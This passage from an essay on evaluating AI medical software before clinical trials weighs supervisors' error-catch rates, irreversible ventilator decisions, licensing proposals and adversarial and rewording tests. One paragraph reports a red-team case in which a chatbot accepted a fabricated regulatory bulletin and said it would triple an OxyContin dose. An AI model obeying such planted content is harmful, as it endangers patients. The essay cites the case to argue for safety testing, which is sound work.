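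The experiments on deference give some idea of what to put in the last term.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care doctors who could also ask a senior | 92% | 0.16 |
| Intensive care doctors alone | 83% | 0.34 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 1.1 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 1.6 |

The rows for radiologists overstate the effect of deference, because these readers also misread about a fifth of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions. Even so, the expected loss from the same software varies tenfold depending on who supervises it. If a protocol specifies "physician oversight" without a measured catch rate, the board lacks one of the three numbers it needs.

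The rule counts only losses, so a board must weigh them against the possible gain. If there is an 80% chance that the system is better, and the benefit would then be 1 unit, the expected gain is 0.8. If supervisors also block 29% of good recommendations, as the doctors in Festor's study did, the gain falls to 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. That is still more than the loss of 0.34 if supervisors catch 83% of errors, as the same doctors did, but less than the loss of 1.0 if they catch only half. The knowledge gained from the trial is also a benefit and could justify a small net loss.

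An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 sorts medical devices built on generative AI by two similar considerations, which Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as how independently the device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. The article adds that functions for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the approach but warns that a framework badly calibrated in either direction could delay access to useful tools.

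### Choices that nobody can undo

Supervisors may get several chances to catch a reversible error. Suppose a wrong renewal does 1 unit of harm a month for ten months, or 10 in all if nobody catches it, and a monthly check catches half of the errors that remain. The harm then averages 0.5 in the first month, 0.25 in the second and so on, or about 1 in total. With a 20% chance that the system is worse, the expected loss is about 0.2.

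Wrongly withdrawing a ventilator does all its harm at once. If a wrong withdrawal also counts as 10, the chance that the system is worse is 20%, and a single check catches half of such errors, the expected loss is 1.0. To reduce the loss to 0.2, the researchers would have to lower that chance to 4%, which they could do only with more evidence before the trial.

The calculation makes the renewal software look better than it is, because it treats each monthly check as an independent chance to catch a problem. A doctor who misses a problem in March may well miss it in April for the same reason, and the doctors in Vinas's experiments did not correct their view after seeing dozens of outcomes. Some harm from a wrong renewal, such as a stroke, is also permanent.

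A trial could let an estimate delay the withdrawal of a ventilator but never prompt it, on the view that wrongly continuing is the safer error because the family can still change its mind. This rule would protect Ruth but put Daniel at risk. If he recovered enough to breathe unaided, there would be no ventilator to withdraw, and he could live for years in the state he dreaded.

### Where the rule fails

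Applying the rule requires a number for harm, and harm to people's values has no agreed scale. In the earlier invented example, the ventilator software corrects 12 wrong decisions in 100 cases and causes 7 new ones. Suppose the 12 would have kept people alive against their wishes, and the 7 end lives that people wanted to continue. Anyone who thinks an unwanted death is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an unwanted survival should then conclude that the software does net harm. The estimated chance that the system is worse therefore depends on this value judgment too, although it looks purely factual.

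Some comparisons do not depend on the number the board gives to an unwanted death. If two versions of the ventilator trial carry the same risks but families miss 10% of errors in one and 50% in the other, the expected loss is five times higher in the second. The rule can therefore help a board choose between designs for the same decision, but not determine whether the better design is good enough.

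### Standards a system could meet first

Since the rule gives no threshold, boards may prefer to set a test that the software must pass before its first trial. The most obvious test is whether it does as well as whoever makes the decision now. For a renewal, the software would have to agree with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other. For life support, it would have to predict people's answers at least as well as their relatives do.

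Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether AI should be licensed the way states license doctors. Under the proposal, as summarised by Penn LDI, an AI would pass national examinations and then complete a supervised pilot in an accredited health system, like a doctor's residency. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and how independently. A board could investigate complaints and suspend or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for riskier functions, and the developer for more autonomous ones.

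Bergman, Emanuel and Robert Wachter published a more specific version in April 2026. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period, it would receive a licence for one or two years, perhaps to take patients' histories but not to prescribe. The FDA's discussion paper also considers a "competency-based approach", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments.

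The exam is the weak part, because an exam that nearly every leading model passes would keep very few systems out of a trial. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, cites a 96% score by OpenAI's o1-preview on licensing-exam-style questions and asks whether such scores show competence in practice. Bressman himself wrote in 2026 that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark".

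Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, welcome the flexibility of licensing but see gaps. A central regulator would still have to test each model for its particular dangers before deployment, liability remains a "thorny question", and it is unclear whether licensing boards could acquire the expertise. The supervised pilot would itself be the first trial, so licensing does little to settle what evidence should come before it, unless the technical tests are much more demanding than the exam.

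Adversarial testing can reveal a system's weaknesses before patients encounter them, but a system that resists manipulation may still make bad decisions for honest users. In January 2026, the security firm Mindgard gave Doctronic's public chatbot a fabricated regulatory bulletin. The chatbot accepted it and said it would triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Doctronic and Utah pointed out that the pilot used a different, hardened system and excludes controlled substances. The Next Web calls that reassuring but not conclusive.

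**Stable choices.** A system should also give the same answer when someone rewords a case without changing its facts or the patient's values. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative systems can respond differently to similar inputs. If staff treated an estimate below 20% as a reason to withdraw Ruth's ventilator, rewording that moved the estimate from 22% to 18% could end her life.

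Published evidence on medical value judgments covers only part of what a board needs. Chandak and colleagues found that the models they tested were mostly consistent when asked the same question again, but repeating a question is an easier test than rewording it. A board should also ask for Basu's test of changing what the patient wants, because a program that always recommends withdrawal is perfectly stable even though it ignores the patient's wishes. The shared collection of ethical test cases that Bisson and colleagues propose could include several wordings of each case and versions in which the patient's values are reversed.

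| Standard | Drug renewal | Life-support decision |
|---|---|---|
| Match the person who decides now | Doctors can judge the same requests, but their agreement does not show that the patient still wants the drug | Researchers can test this only on people who can still answer, and should compare people facing the same scenario |
| Pass a licensing-style assessment | An exam can test knowledge of drugs, and a supervised period can test how the software handles requests | No exam answer is right for both Ruth and Daniel, and a supervisor cannot mark the software's estimates |
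| Survive adversarial testing | Testers can submit false labels, hide symptoms or invent new guidelines | Testers can forge an email or leave out letters, as a relative with an interest in the outcome might |
| Give stable choices | "My legs ache" and "I have muscle pain" should lead to the same follow-up questions | Asking about "continuing" or "withdrawing" should give the same estimate, while reversing the patient's values should change it |

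If an AI system for renewing prescriptions passes the adversarial and rewording tests and then a silent trial, that would be a reasonable basis for a first trial in which doctors approve every prescription. The doctors can catch many errors, and patients can stop taking a drug.

The ventilator software should have to pass more demanding tests even if it only informs families. Its makers should first show that it can distinguish between people who want different things in the same situation, and measure in a simulation how often families reject wrong estimates. If the software withdrew ventilators on its own, nobody could catch an error, and the expected loss in the example would be the full 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. Meeting all four standards would not justify a first trial in which the software acts on its own, because none of them can measure how often it is wrong about patients who can no longer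 answer.
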